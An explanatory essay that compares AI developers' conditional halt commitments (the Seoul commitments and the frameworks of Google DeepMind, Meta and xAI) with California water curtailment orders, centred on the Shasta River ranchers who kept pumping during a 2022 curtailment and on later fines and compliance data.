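# Whether conditional halt commitments hold up under commercial pressure

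## What a conditional halt commitment is and who has made one

A conditional halt commitment is a promise, or a legal duty, to stop a named activity if a condition set in advance is met. An irrigator may have to shut off the pumps when a river falls below a certain flow. A factory owner may have to close a production line that fails an inspection. Several AI developers have published policies under which they would hold back a model that proved too dangerous. In each case, whoever runs the activity (the operator) knows the rule well before it applies. The open question is whether the operator will stop once doing so means losing revenue, market position or the confidence of investors.

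### The parts of a commitment

A complete commitment has five parts: a trigger, someone who decides whether it has occurred, the activity that must stop, a release condition (what the operator must show before restarting) and a penalty for carrying on. Many real commitments lack at least one of these, and an operator under pressure has a strong incentive to look for what is missing.

Tarn Labs, an invented developer, fears that its next model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. It has volunteers with no training in biology attempt 100 harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hard steps of weapon-making, with the model's help. Three outside biologists, whom the company cannot dismiss, score the attempts and announce the result. If the volunteers succeed on more than ten tasks, Tarn must stop training the model and switch off customers' access to it, though it may keep selling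 its older ones. It may resume once an outside team has spent two weeks trying to get weapons advice out of the model and failed. For every day that Tarn fails to halt when required, it owes $2 million to a public health fund, which can sue for the money.

Small changes of wording would make this promise much weaker. If the chief executive scores the tests, the person interpreting an ambiguous result must also explain the lost sales to investors. If only customer access has to stop, training continues, and Tarn ends up with a stronger model that it will want to sell even more. Without a release condition, the halt lasts only until the company decides it is comfortable with the risk. And if nobody can sue, no court can make Tarn pay the $2 million.

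Outside AI, the parts of a conditional halt commitment often take established legal forms. A curtailment order is a government order that requires water users to stop or reduce their diversions when flows fall too low. In the western United States, it usually applies first to holders of the newest water rights, because older rights have priority. A consent decree is a settlement between a government and a defendant that a court enters as an order. If the defendant breaks it, the government can ask the judge to enforce it without having to prove the original case. A stipulated penalty is a sum that the two sides fix in the decree for each breach or each day of breach. To collect it, the government has to show that the breach happened, but not how much damage it did.

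An obligation to halt can come from a state order, a legal settlement or a company's own policy, and these differ mostly in who can change them. An operator can challenge a state's order but cannot change it. An operator facing a lawsuit can sign a settlement, and once that becomes a consent decree, only a judge can change it. A company that writes its own policy can also rewrite it, and AI developers often revise theirs. Anthropic (2026) lists three new editions of its safety policy that took effect between late April and early July 2026. Constantin (2026) reports, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI began rewriting its own framework after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattack ability.

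### When stopping pays

Whatever the source of the duty, a simple test shows which way the money points. Stopping pays when

p × F + L > G

Here G is what the operator gains by continuing, compared with stopping. F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the operator will have to pay it. L covers the other losses from continuing, such as customers who leave, staff who resign or tougher rules later.

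Suppose Tarn's new model earns $1 million a day and the halt would last 100 days, so G is $100 million. The penalty of $2 million a day would total $200 million over the same period. Tarn's lawyers put the chance of having to pay it at 20 per cent, and its managers expect to lose $30 million from departing customers and staff. The left side is then $40 million plus $30 million, or $70 million, so Tarn comes out $30 million ahead by carrying on, even though the daily penalty is twice the daily gain. If the lawyers' estimate rises to 40 per cent, the left side becomes $110 million and Tarn does better by stopping. The break-even point is a 35 per cent chance of paying. If a policy has no penalty, p × F is zero, which leaves only the $30 million loss to set against the $100 million gain.

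This test is crude. It treats the operator as caring only about money, but real managers sometimes stop because they think it is right or because the danger frightens them. It also depends on the operator's own estimates of p and L, which outsiders rarely see. Still, it shows how much a halt without an enforceable penalty depends on goodwill and reputation.

It also helps explain why companies make promises they later regret. When Tarn signs, it may see only a 5 per cent chance that the trigger will occur. The expected cost of keeping the promise is then 5 per cent of $100 million, or $5 million, and the approval of regulators and customers could easily be worth more than that. If the trigger does occur, the cost becomes the full $100 million, and Tarn has already enjoyed the approval. Keeping the promise is then no longer the best plan, even though it was when Tarn signed, a problem economists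 call time inconsistency.

Triggers also tend to occur when stopping is most expensive. Rivers run low in the dry weeks when crops most need water. A model that crosses a threshold for dangerous ability is likely to be its developer's most capable product, and so probably its most valuable one. G is even larger if rivals keep selling in the meantime, because customers who leave during the 100 days may not come back.

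### If-then commitments in AI

Conditional halts in AI grew out of what Holden Karnofsky called if-then commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and it will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. Karnofsky called X a tripwire, and most developers now call it a capability threshold.

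Karnofsky's main example was a model that could help a malicious person make a chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The tripwire is the point at which the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance above 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Past that point, the developer may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky thought this probably meant pausing development at the first warning signs, before the model reached the tripwire. Because tests can miss an ability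 that better prompting or extra tools would bring out, he favoured requiring developers to act while the model still seems some way short of the tripwire.

When Karnofsky wrote about conditional halt commitments, the idea was about a year old. He had worked on it in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic published the first such company policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had since followed. Part of the appeal, in his account, was that people who disagreed about AI could sign the same text. Those who expected dangerous abilities soon would get safeguards soon, and those who expected them much later or never could assume the commitment would require little more than running some tests. This makes signatures easier to get, but it also means that some signers may have agreed because they never expected to have to halt.

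Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to "stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities", and he thought the scheme would eventually need outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination. He also saw a case for escape clauses, which would let a company drop its commitments if a rival that had made none was close to building more capable models. Such a clause protects careful developers from losing to careless ones. But G is likely to be highest when such a rival is close, so the clause releases the operator when its promise would be hardest to keep.

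By then, sixteen organisations had already made a broader commitment. Britain and South Korea announced it at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, and the UK government published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China, and the UK government had added more names by February 2025. Each agreed to set thresholds above which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. In the extreme, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, welcomed these as "companies' commitments to halt their models".

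The Seoul text clearly defines only one of the five parts, the activity that must stop. Each company sets its own trigger, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has reached it. Work can resume only once the risk is back under the threshold, again by the company's own measurement. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitment.

The signatories were to have their thresholds ready for a summit in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates some of the current policies, lists twelve developers with a published policy. The list includes ten of the original sixteen signatories. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi.

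A lesser promise in the text, on transparency, gave an early sign of how much the text would bind its signatories. In spring 2025 Google released its model Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety report, and would not answer direct questions about whether British or American government testers had examined it. Fortune (2025) judged that Google may have violated what it agreed to in Seoul. The text set no penalty, so the consequence was bad press. Publishing a report on time costs a company far less than halting a model, so the episode is a bad sign for the promise to halt, though it doesn't prove that companies would break it.

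### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now promise

Companies set out the working versions of these promises in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. The current frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI differ in what has to stop, but under all three the company itself decides whether a halt is due and owes nobody a fixed sum if it carries on.

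Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had an explicit pause clause, which Karnofsky quoted in his Carnegie Endowment paper. If a model reached the thresholds before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". The second "or" allowed Google to avoid a pause by adding protocols, which could be as modest as more precise early-warning tests. Version 3.1, from April 2026, was still the newest edition in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). The rules on accepting risk in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) have no equivalent pause clause. Under those rules, once a model reaches one of the thresholds, Google will deploy it externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable".

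That gate does not block training. For models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation, Google requires the safeguards on use only for external deployment, "not internal deployment or further development". For models that could speed up AI research itself or slip out of human control, it also requires them for high-risk uses inside the company, but again exempts further development. Development still requires that the weights have a recommended level of security, that Google judge their existing security adequate (for example, because it matches what other developers give similar models), or that Google decide the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

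Google may also count the risk added by its own release as low if a competitor has already released a similarly capable model with few safeguards. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but in a commitment it works rather like Karnofsky's escape clause, except that the company never has to announce that it is using it. It is also not obvious who the "appropriate governance function" is. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear in its scorecard *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It called on Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments".

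On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would keep its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being and give it only to vetted cybersecurity experts, so that hackers could not misuse it, according to eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This restricted the model's release, the activity version 3.1 covers most firmly.

Meta's promise extends further into development, though the company has softened the wording. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta wrote that if a model reached the critical risk threshold and nothing could mitigate the danger, "we will stop development". Version 2, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, omits those words from the matching sentence and refers to a table of measures instead. The table allows Meta to proceed with development of a critical model "only if catastrophic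 risks are within acceptable levels", but does not define acceptable. A later passage is stricter, which leaves the commitment open to two readings. It says Meta will continue developing such a model only after it has finished its risk assessments and has working, validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower", the lowest of its three grades.

Meta specifies that the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk grade, and that either can demand more tests or safeguards before a deployment. Both are company executives, and the director works under the Chief AI Officer, who must approve a deployment. Commercial considerations also limit Meta's promise to protect a critical model's weights against theft and tampering, which applies only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

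On paper, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the broadest halt commitment of the three. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) commits to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". Otherwise, all three activities would have to stop. However, the trigger for stopping is weak. xAI (2025) described its August 2025 framework as setting out "quantitative thresholds". The 2026 text has risk tiers, safety margins and an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence", but no figure that an outsider could check a model against, and the sentence about acceptable risk does not specify who makes the determination.

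A separate clause covers emergencies involving a model already in use. If letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the likelihood of a risk, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" until it has a more targeted response. Because this shutdown is optional, any duty to switch the model off has to come from the earlier sentence on acceptable risk, and so depends on xAI itself finding that the risk has become unacceptable.

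## The Shasta River irrigators who pumped through a curtailment order in 2022

In August 2022, ranchers on California's Shasta River pumped water for a week in defiance of a curtailment order. A public river gauge supplied the order's trigger, a state agency decided when the halt applied, and the law set a maximum fine for each day of violation. The ranchers pumped anyway, largely because the fine was tiny compared with the cost of going without water. Under the AI frameworks, the company decides for itself whether its trigger has been met, and it owes no fixed penalty for a breach.

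### The order and its trigger

The Shasta flows into the Klamath River, where the Karuk and Yurok tribes fish for salmon. In August 2021, during a severe drought, the State Water Resources Control Board, which administers California's water rights, adopted an emergency minimum flow for the Shasta. The summer minimum was 50 cubic feet per second (cfs), measured at a federal gauge near Yreka. When the flow fell below that, the Board could issue curtailment orders, starting with the newest water rights. It suspended the orders, also by priority, when the flow recovered and stayed up.

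The Shasta River Water Association pumps water from the river into canals that serve about 80 ranchers and farmers. Its right to take 42 cfs dates from November 1912, and the Board's first curtailment order, in September 2021, covered no older right. Cervantes (2022), the Board's enforcement manager, acknowledged that the association had cooperated until recently, adjusting its pumping in real time to help keep the river at the minimum flow. But by mid-August 2022, the flow was below 50 cfs even with the association's pumps off, and the Board had extended curtailment to rights dating back to 1885.

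### Eight days in August

On 17 August the association wrote to the Board that it would start pumping. Madden quoted the letter in *Northern California ranchers defy state orders to cut water usage*. The association said it had chosen to follow a "suggested curtailment of 15%", and that it would water livestock in the heat, fill ponds for fighting fires and wet the ground around trees. The pumps went on during the night of the 17th. The Board recorded the letter's arrival as 17 August in one document and 18 August in later ones.

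State Water Board staff inspected the site on 18 August and saw water reaching several members' land. According to the Board's *Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* of November 2022, three of the association's directors told the inspectors that they were taking about 30 cfs, which was an estimate because they had no working flowmeter. They said they would try to leave 20 to 25 cfs in the river, at most half the required minimum, and would keep pumping for as long as members asked for water.

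The flow at the gauge had already dropped from 46.8 to 18.1 cfs when Cervantes sent a notice of violation the same day. He told the association to stop immediately, warned of fines of up to $500 a day, and said heavier fines or a court injunction could follow.

The heavier fines depended on a second document, the State Water Board's *Draft Cease and Desist Order* (2022), issued on 19 August. Violating a final order during a drought emergency could bring a fine of $10,000 a day, but the rate stayed at $500 until the order became final. The association had 20 days from receiving the draft to request a hearing, and the Board could not finalize the order until that period had ended or a hearing had taken place.

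The association kept pumping. On the morning of 24 August the river fell to 11.7 cfs by the Board's figure that day, or 12.2 cfs by the Board's later complaint, and the association switched off its pumps the same day. The Board counted eight days of violation for about seven days of pumping because it included every calendar day on which the pumps had run.

The cease-and-desist order became final on 12 September, nineteen days after the pumping had ended. In November the State Water Board proposed the maximum fine of $4,000, and the association did not ask for a hearing. The Board's *Administrative Civil Liability Order* (2022) made the fine final on 2 December. According to the Sierra Club's *River Rights Gone Wrong in California*, the association paid, although its president, Jim Scala, had wanted to fight the fine in court.

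### The ranchers' reasons and the Board's reply

The ranchers explained why they pumped to CalMatters, a California news site, in a report that also ran in Piedmont Exedra as *Ranchers, tribes, state officials clash over Shasta River water*. Their cattle drink from ponds that the canals normally fill. With the canals empty, the ponds had shrunk to mud, and animals were wading in and getting stuck. Rick Lemos, a rancher and a director of the association, said one of his cows had died that way. Ranchers were also trucking in water and buying hay to replace dead pasture. Lemos had spent about $50,000 on hay so far that year, and Scala more than $100,000 over two years. Scala thought he might have to sell half his herd.

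The Board answered these arguments in a public statement on 24 August. Firefighters could already draw on the river if they needed to, and the rules allowed exceptions for basic human needs and some livestock. The State Water Board (2022) said the association "has not applied for any exceptions to the curtailment order".

That was wrong, according to the Board's own papers. Five days earlier, its staff had noted in a footnote to the draft order that the association had a pending petition for 1 cfs to water about 5,000 cattle. The Board later gave the filing date as 5 August, twelve days before the pumps went on. It approved 0.24 cfs of the request on 21 September, 47 days after the filing and four weeks after the pumps went off.

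The ranchers had a fair complaint about the delay, because cattle with nothing to drink can't wait 47 days for permission. But they took about 30 times the flow they had requested in their petition and 125 times what the Board eventually allowed. The directors told inspectors that the water was for irrigation, and the rules had no exception for that.

The two sides also disagreed about the damage. A regional manager at the state's fish and wildlife department thought some young fish had probably died. Johnson wrote on behalf of local farmers in *Ranchers did not kill fish in the Shasta River* that the water there was already too warm for salmon, so none would have been present. The Board could impose its fine without settling this, because the violation was diverting water during a curtailment. It did cite the threat to fish as a reason for seeking the maximum fine.

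### What the water cost

Eight days of pumping at the directors' estimate of 30 cfs comes to

30 × 86,400 × 8 ÷ 43,560 ≈ 476 acre-feet

The $4,000 fine came to $50 for each of the 80 members, or about $8.40 per acre-foot, the volume of water that covers an acre of land one foot deep.

The true volume may have been smaller. California Fisheries Blog's *Update on Shasta River* (2022) puts the diversion at about 20 cfs for about a week, based on a gauge upstream of Montague. That would be roughly 278 acre-feet, at a price of $14.40 per acre-foot.

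The water was cheap even at the price of the full fine. Lemos's share of the fine was about a thousandth of what he had already spent on hay that year, and the entire fine was 8 per cent of it. He later valued the cattle at $1,200 a head, so the association would have covered the fine by saving four of its 5,000 cows. In the p × F + L test, F was so small that even the certainty of being fined made little difference.

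Lemos told CalMatters that breaking the order "was the cheapest way I could have got by". Julé Rizzardo, the Board official who signed the fine, conceded that the gains from breaking a curtailment order can exceed the available penalties.

The 20-day window strengthened the financial case for pumping. Lemos said the directors had discussed it, and that they could afford $500 a day but not $10,000. They knew the higher rate was coming, he said, and "that's why we pumped the water before it happened". If they had kept pumping until the day before the order became final, they would have owed $500 a day for 26 days, a total of $13,000, or about $160 a member.

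The Board could have sought a court injunction, and Lemos seemed surprised that it didn't. Yvonne West, the Board's head of enforcement, told Becker (2023), in *California ranchers intentionally violated an emergency water order*, that her office had expected litigation to be long and costly and thought its own notices would work faster. In hindsight, she said, the notices had not brought the compliance her office hoped for.

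Those notices probably did not even cause the pumping to end. Lemos said the ranchers stopped because they had filled their ponds, which was the plan from the start. On the last day, Scala said his only regret was not starting earlier. The $10,000 rate gave them a reason not to keep pumping much longer, but it was still about two weeks away at the earliest.

### How AB 460 raised the price

The fine embarrassed the state, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to raise it, which the governor signed in September 2024. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 460* (2024), anyone who diverts water in violation of a curtailment order can owe up to $10,000 a day from the first day, plus $2,500 for every acre-foot taken. For most other violations of the Board's orders and regulations, the maximum rose only from $500 to $1,000 a day.

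The law also requires yearly adjustments for inflation. *Report on Implementation of AB 460* (Grimm, 2025) lists the rates that took effect on 1 January 2026. The charge per acre-foot rose to $3,000, while the law's rounding rules kept the daily fine at $10,000. The maximum penalties for the same eight days and 476 acre-feet compare as follows.

| | Law in 2022 | AB 460 as passed | Rates since January 2026 |
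|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fines | $4,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Charge for the water | none | $1,190,000 | $1,428,000 |
| Total | $4,000 | $1,270,000 | $1,508,000 |
| Per member | $50 | $15,900 | $18,900 |
| Per acre-foot | $8.40 | $2,670 | $3,170 |

The serious fines now begin at once, so an operator can no longer pump cheaply during a three-week delay and stop before they start, as the association did.

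Nearly all of the new penalty comes from the charge for water, so measurement matters much more than it did in 2022. If the association had been taking 20 cfs instead of 30, the maximum at current rates would fall by about $476,000. An irrigator without a working flowmeter now has more to gain by disputing how much water it took. The Board seems to have seen this problem early, since its 2022 draft order required the association to keep a working meter for any future diversions.

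These are also maximums. The Board has to weigh the harm done, how long the breach lasted and what the operator did to correct it, and it may impose much less. In July 2026, for example, the State Water Board (2026) proposed a $300,000 penalty against an irrigation district in the neighbouring Scott Valley.

The law did little to help the Board stop the pumping. Bauer-Kahan's original bill would have let the Board issue interim orders that took effect immediately in urgent cases. Farm groups and water agencies objected that these orders could affect people who were diverting water legally. CalMatters (2024) reported that she removed the provision and their opposition fell away. A cease-and-desist order still comes with a 20-day window, during which an operator who is willing to pay can keep pumping unless a court intervenes.

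Lemos gave two answers about whether the new fines would have deterred the ranchers. In August 2022 he said that pumping at $10,000 a day would not have been worth it. The following June he told Becker that such a fine would have made the ranchers think again, but that he was "not so sure we wouldn't have done it again". He pointed to 5,000 cattle worth $1,200 each, or $6 million. If the whole herd had been about to die, even a $1.5 million penalty would have been cheaper than losing it. The ranchers probably stood to lose less than that, because they could sell some animals, if at a loss, and buy feed and water for others. Still, a fixed maximum fine can be too small to deter people in the emergencies that make them want to break the rule.

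The association does not seem to have violated a curtailment order under the new law. The State Water Board's *Water Rights Enforcement* list of violation notices for the Scott and Shasta valleys, which runs to July 2026, includes it only once, for August 2022. The larger fines may have deterred it, or it may not have been as desperate since. Other irrigators in the two valleys continued to receive notices after the law passed.

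### The Klamath canal that closed

In the same week, another group of irrigators in the Klamath basin, the Klamath Irrigation District in southern Oregon, announced that it would defy a halt, but backed down within a day. The district delivers water from Upper Klamath Lake through the A Canal. The US Bureau of Reclamation manages the wider system and decides each year how much water irrigators may have.

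In April 2022 the bureau had announced a small allocation and $20 million in drought aid. An official said then that only districts that kept to the plan would qualify for the aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *As drought persists, government says Klamath farmers will be allocated limited water* (2022). The district therefore knew months ahead that it might lose the aid if it defied the plan.

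Capital Press' *Klamath district complies with water shutoff after feds threaten funding* (2022) reports that on 19 August the bureau declared that the irrigators' supply had run out and ordered the districts to stop diverting. On the 22nd the district's board authorised its manager, Gene Souza, to keep the canal running, arguing that the bureau had given no legal justification for the early shutdown. Later that day the bureau wrote that all land served by the district would lose access to the $20 million unless the district complied. The board held an emergency meeting on the 23rd and closed the canal.

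Closing it was expensive. In a radio interview published as *As water supplies remain limited in the Klamath Basin, frustration grows* (Castillo, 2022), Souza said that most of the potatoes in the ground were still smaller than an AA battery and that the onions would probably die. The Klamath growers may well have had as much to lose by stopping as the Shasta ranchers did.

But they stood to lose aid worth 5,000 times the Shasta fine. The bureau could also act faster, since it only had to withhold money, whereas the California Board had to follow a procedure to collect a fine.

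Souza also said the district backed down because the bureau's threat covered seven neighbouring districts and companies and almost 100 individuals, all of whom received water through its canals. He said the district would have held firm if only its own aid had been at risk. He made this claim after the fact, but there is some support for it. Earlier that year, 83 per cent of the district's voting members had backed pursuing water deliveries, knowing that this could complicate their aid. If Souza was right, the district gave way mainly to spare its neighbours, a motive that a calculation of its own profit and loss would not have included.

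The Klamath trigger was also more disputed than the Shasta one. The bureau had raised the lake level it wanted to protect by almost half a foot, which the irrigators estimated denied them nearly 45,000 acre-feet of water. On the Shasta, ranchers thought the 50 cfs minimum was too high, but anyone could look up whether the river had met it. The halt nevertheless held on the Klamath and failed on the Shasta. A clear trigger evidently does not stop an operator by itself, and these two cases suggest that a large loss, imposed quickly, matters more.

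Two cases cannot establish that, or separate the effects of the threat's size, its speed and pressure from neighbours, because all three differed between the cases. The irrigators' needs differed too. A week of pumping was enough to fill the Shasta ranchers' ponds, but the Klamath district's potatoes and onions needed water until the end of the season. The district would have had to hold out for weeks to save them, which would have given the government much more time to respond. Both cases also drew attention because the operators announced that they would disobey. Other irrigators on the Shasta, some with older rights than the association's, obeyed the same restrictions that August without making the news.

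## Curtailment orders across California and Idaho

The Shasta association announced in writing that it would pump. Irrigators who cheat quietly make no such announcement, so counting open refusals does not measure how many people obeyed. California curtailed thousands of water rights in each of its last two major droughts, in 2014–2015 and 2021–2022, and checked compliance mainly by asking the rights holders whether they had stopped. A researcher later used satellite data to check two neighbouring valleys and found that water use had fallen in only one of them.

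### Who said they had stopped

In 2014 California's State Water Resources Control Board curtailed 9,463 water rights in five watersheds and asked the holders to return a form. By early January 2015 it had received 3,588 forms, or 38 per cent, according to its *2014 Curtailment Certification Response Summary* (2015). But excluding the Scott River, the rights of those who replied made up 84 per cent of the curtailed total by face value, the maximum amount of water that a right allows its holder to take.

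The pattern was similar in 2015. The Los Angeles Times' *Most water rights holders facing cuts miss state compliance deadline* (2015) reported that by 22 June the Board had issued 9,112 curtailments and received 2,814 replies, or 31 per cent. Measured by water demand, the response rate was 78 per cent. David Aladjem, a Sacramento water lawyer, blamed the low count on small farmers who were bad at paperwork. He predicted that "upward of 90%" would comply, because inspectors had found most people obeying the year before.

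Returning a form did not necessarily mean that the holder had stopped diverting water. In the 2014 summary, returned forms account for 84 per cent of face value, but those in a further column, "returned & diversion curtailed", account for 8.3 per cent. The Board does not explain this column. If it means what it seems to, the holders of most of the water returned the form without reporting that they had stopped.

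Many of those who kept diverting water after a curtailment notice may have had a lawful reason. The State Water Resources Control Board's *Recommendations for Improving the Administration of the Water Rights Priority System* (2015) reports that staff found many people who had received a notice for a newer right and kept diverting under an older one. Some claimed a riparian right, which comes with owning land beside a stream. Others claimed a right from before December 1914, when California's permit system took effect. In many cases the Board had not known about the older claim.

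Staff made about 947 field inspections in 2014, roughly one for every ten curtailed rights. They usually had to arrange access first, which gave anyone pumping illegally time to stop. Some diverters did not collect certified letters or ignored phone calls, and a few refused entry, so staff needed a warrant. The inspectors found "potential unauthorized diversions", but the Board's account of the inspections does not give the number found.

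Other water users did some of the monitoring. The Board received about 172 complaints between January and October 2014, compared with 54 in the same months of 2013. Under a priority system, holders of older rights have a reason to report people with newer rights who keep pumping, because the pumping takes water from them. The same rivalry can also weaken a halt. In 2015 Steve Knell, who managed the Oakdale Irrigation District, asked why farmers with senior rights should give up any water when most junior holders had not confirmed that they had stopped. He said some junior holders were still pumping.

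In August 2021 the State Water Resources Control Board curtailed about 4,500 of the 6,600 right holders in the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta, according to its *State Water Board Orders Delta Curtailments* (2021). The Delta's watershed covers about a fifth of California. That same month the Board curtailed more than 1,500 rights on the upper Russian River. A June 2022 update affected more than 4,000 rights in the Delta watershed, according to the law firm Downey Brand's notice to clients, *State Water Board Issues Sweeping Water Right Curtailment Order in 2022* (2022).

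The State Water Resources Control Board also required holders in the Delta to certify their forms under penalty of perjury by 3 September 2021, according to JD Supra's *Curtailments Ordered in the Delta Watershed*. Two weeks after that deadline, the Board opened a public tracker of responses, which it announced in its *Update on Curtailment Status of Water Rights and Claims in the Delta* (2021). The threat of perjury gives holders a reason to answer truthfully, but the forms are still their own accounts of their pumping.

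These figures show how many holders had to stop and, for 2014 and part of 2015, how many answered. They do not give a compliance rate for either drought, the number of violations, or the number that ended in a fine. The State Water Board's list for the Scott and Shasta valleys has 45 notices of violation through the end of August 2026, including 12 from 2022. A notice is an allegation, and a year with more notices may only mean that staff inspected more.

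### What the satellites and gauges showed

The closest thing to a test of self-reported compliance comes from the Scott and Shasta valleys. *Evaluating the hydrologic effects of the 2021–2022 Scott and Shasta irrigation curtailments* (Asarian, 2023) used satellite data to estimate evapotranspiration, the water that fields lose to the air through crops and soil. Well-watered crops cool as they give off water, and satellites can detect the difference in temperature. Asarian compared 2022, when curtailment lasted through the summer, with 2020, when there was none, and checked the results against river gauges. He did the work for a consortium of Klamath tribes, which have a stake in higher flows, but the satellite and gauge data are public.

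In the Shasta Valley, the halt largely worked. From July to October 2022, evapotranspiration averaged 33 cfs less than in 2020, excluding land irrigated from a reservoir that the orders did not directly affect. The river's flow was 31 cfs higher. That gain disappeared from the gauge record in late August, when the association was pumping. Defiance large enough for a gauge to detect was therefore unusual on that river.

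The Scott Valley showed no such change. There, 47 ranches with 15,449 irrigated acres had avoided a full halt to groundwater pumping by agreeing to use 30 per cent less than in an earlier year. Asarian found that none of them had cut evapotranspiration by 30 per cent. The largest cut was 21 per cent, and only two of the ten largest ranches had cut it by at least 4 per cent.

The ranches may still have kept their agreements, because a farmer can pump less by wasting less while the crops use as much water as before. The agreements gave every water-saving practice equal credit, including some, such as smaller sprinkler nozzles, that probably lost more water to the air. But nobody metered the pumping, and the ranches mostly reported on themselves, so it is hard to tell whether some ranches failed to make the cuts they reported or made them with almost no gain to the river.

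Asarian also found 971 acres that drew only on groundwater, had no agreement, and still lost as much water as fully irrigated fields. He called this an apparent violation. A certification form would be unlikely to reveal this kind of breach.

In a later analysis, *Pairing OpenET remotely sensed evapotranspiration with streamflow data*, Asarian, Stanford, Murphy and colleagues (2025) corrected for the weather, which might have explained the contrast between the valleys. They again found lower water use and higher flows on the Shasta and no effect on the Scott, and suggested that crops, reliance on groundwater and the rules themselves might account for the difference. A watermaster, an official who controls diversions on site, had shut off junior users on the Shasta step by step. This probably helped, but comparing two valleys cannot separate its effect from those of the other factors.

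### How the Board decides that supply has run out

Anyone could check the trigger on the Shasta by looking up a gauge, but in most of California the Board has to calculate it. Staff forecast how much water a river system would carry naturally, then add up what right holders have reported using, starting with the oldest rights. Once the total passes the forecast, everyone with a newer right has to stop taking water.

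If a river has a forecast flow of 100 cfs and holders of riparian and pre-1914 rights report using 75, permit holders are left with 25. The Board would allot that water from the oldest permit to the newest and cut off the rest. If the older users take only 60, the river could supply another 15 cfs of permits, and the Board has cut off those permit holders unnecessarily. If the older users take more than they report, the Board cuts off too few permit holders and the river runs short.

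In 2014 the reports of water use were poor and out of date. Holders of riparian and pre-1914 rights filed only once every three years, so their latest complete figures dated from 2010. About 68 per cent of the statements filed in 2012 and 2013 gave estimates because, filers said, measuring would cost too much. Some people counted the same water under two rights. Erik Ekdahl, head of the Board's water rights division, told a conference in 2022 that reported use had been off by 86 per cent in some watersheds (Maven's Notebook, *The tale of curtailments*, 2022). Cleaning up the data took three to six months.

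Even a sound calculation did not produce an enforceable halt in most places. The Board's usual curtailment notice in 2014 and 2015 was a finding that water had run out and did not order anyone to stop. To punish someone who carried on, staff had to inspect the site, draft a case for each right and take it through a formal process. Ekdahl said this could take two to seven years, which was why the Board had historically curtailed so rarely.

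### Two cases that failed on the evidence

The Board tested this approach against two irrigation districts in the Delta. Byron-Bethany, which supplied about 160 growers and the 15,000 residents of a planned community, claimed a right dating from 18 May 1914. On 12 June 2015 the Board announced that there was no water for rights dating from 1903 or later. Its prosecutors alleged that Byron-Bethany kept diverting water from 13 to 25 June, and proposed a penalty of $1,553,250. The other district, West Side, had a licence with a priority date of 1916. Inspectors had found two of its pumps running in May 2015, at an estimated 8 cfs, and the prosecutors sought a cease-and-desist order.

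Both districts asked for a hearing, which began on 21 March 2016. The prosecutors had to prove that no water had been available under each district's right, which meant defending the Board's own calculation. After they presented their case, several parties asked for a dismissal, and the hearing officers agreed that the evidence was too weak. The Los Angeles Times' *Water board moves to dismiss record fine against irrigation district* (2016) quoted their draft order, which cited "inconsistencies in the water availability analysis". The Board adopted the dismissal on 7 June 2016, almost a year after the alleged diversions. It found that its staff had not proved a shortage, but did not find that there had been enough water.

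Byron-Bethany faced a penalty of more than $1.5 million in 2015, while the Shasta association paid only $4,000 in 2022, because the state pursued them for different violations. Prosecutors charged Byron-Bethany with taking water to which it had no right, which carried a maximum fine of $1,000 a day plus $2,500 per acre-foot but required them to prove the shortage. On the Shasta, the Board only had to show that the pumps had run during a curtailment order, which was easy, but the maximum fine was $500 a day. AB 460 raised the penalty for violating a curtailment order.

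### The Board's power over the oldest rights

In its dismissal order, *Consideration of a Proposed Order Dismissing the Administrative Civil Liability Complaint* (2016), the State Water Resources Control Board also asserted that it could act against pre-1914 rights under the same law whenever water ran out at their priority. A trial court in Santa Clara County later rejected that claim and held that the Board had denied the holders of these rights due process by in effect deciding their rights through its calculation. The Board appealed only the ruling on its power to act.

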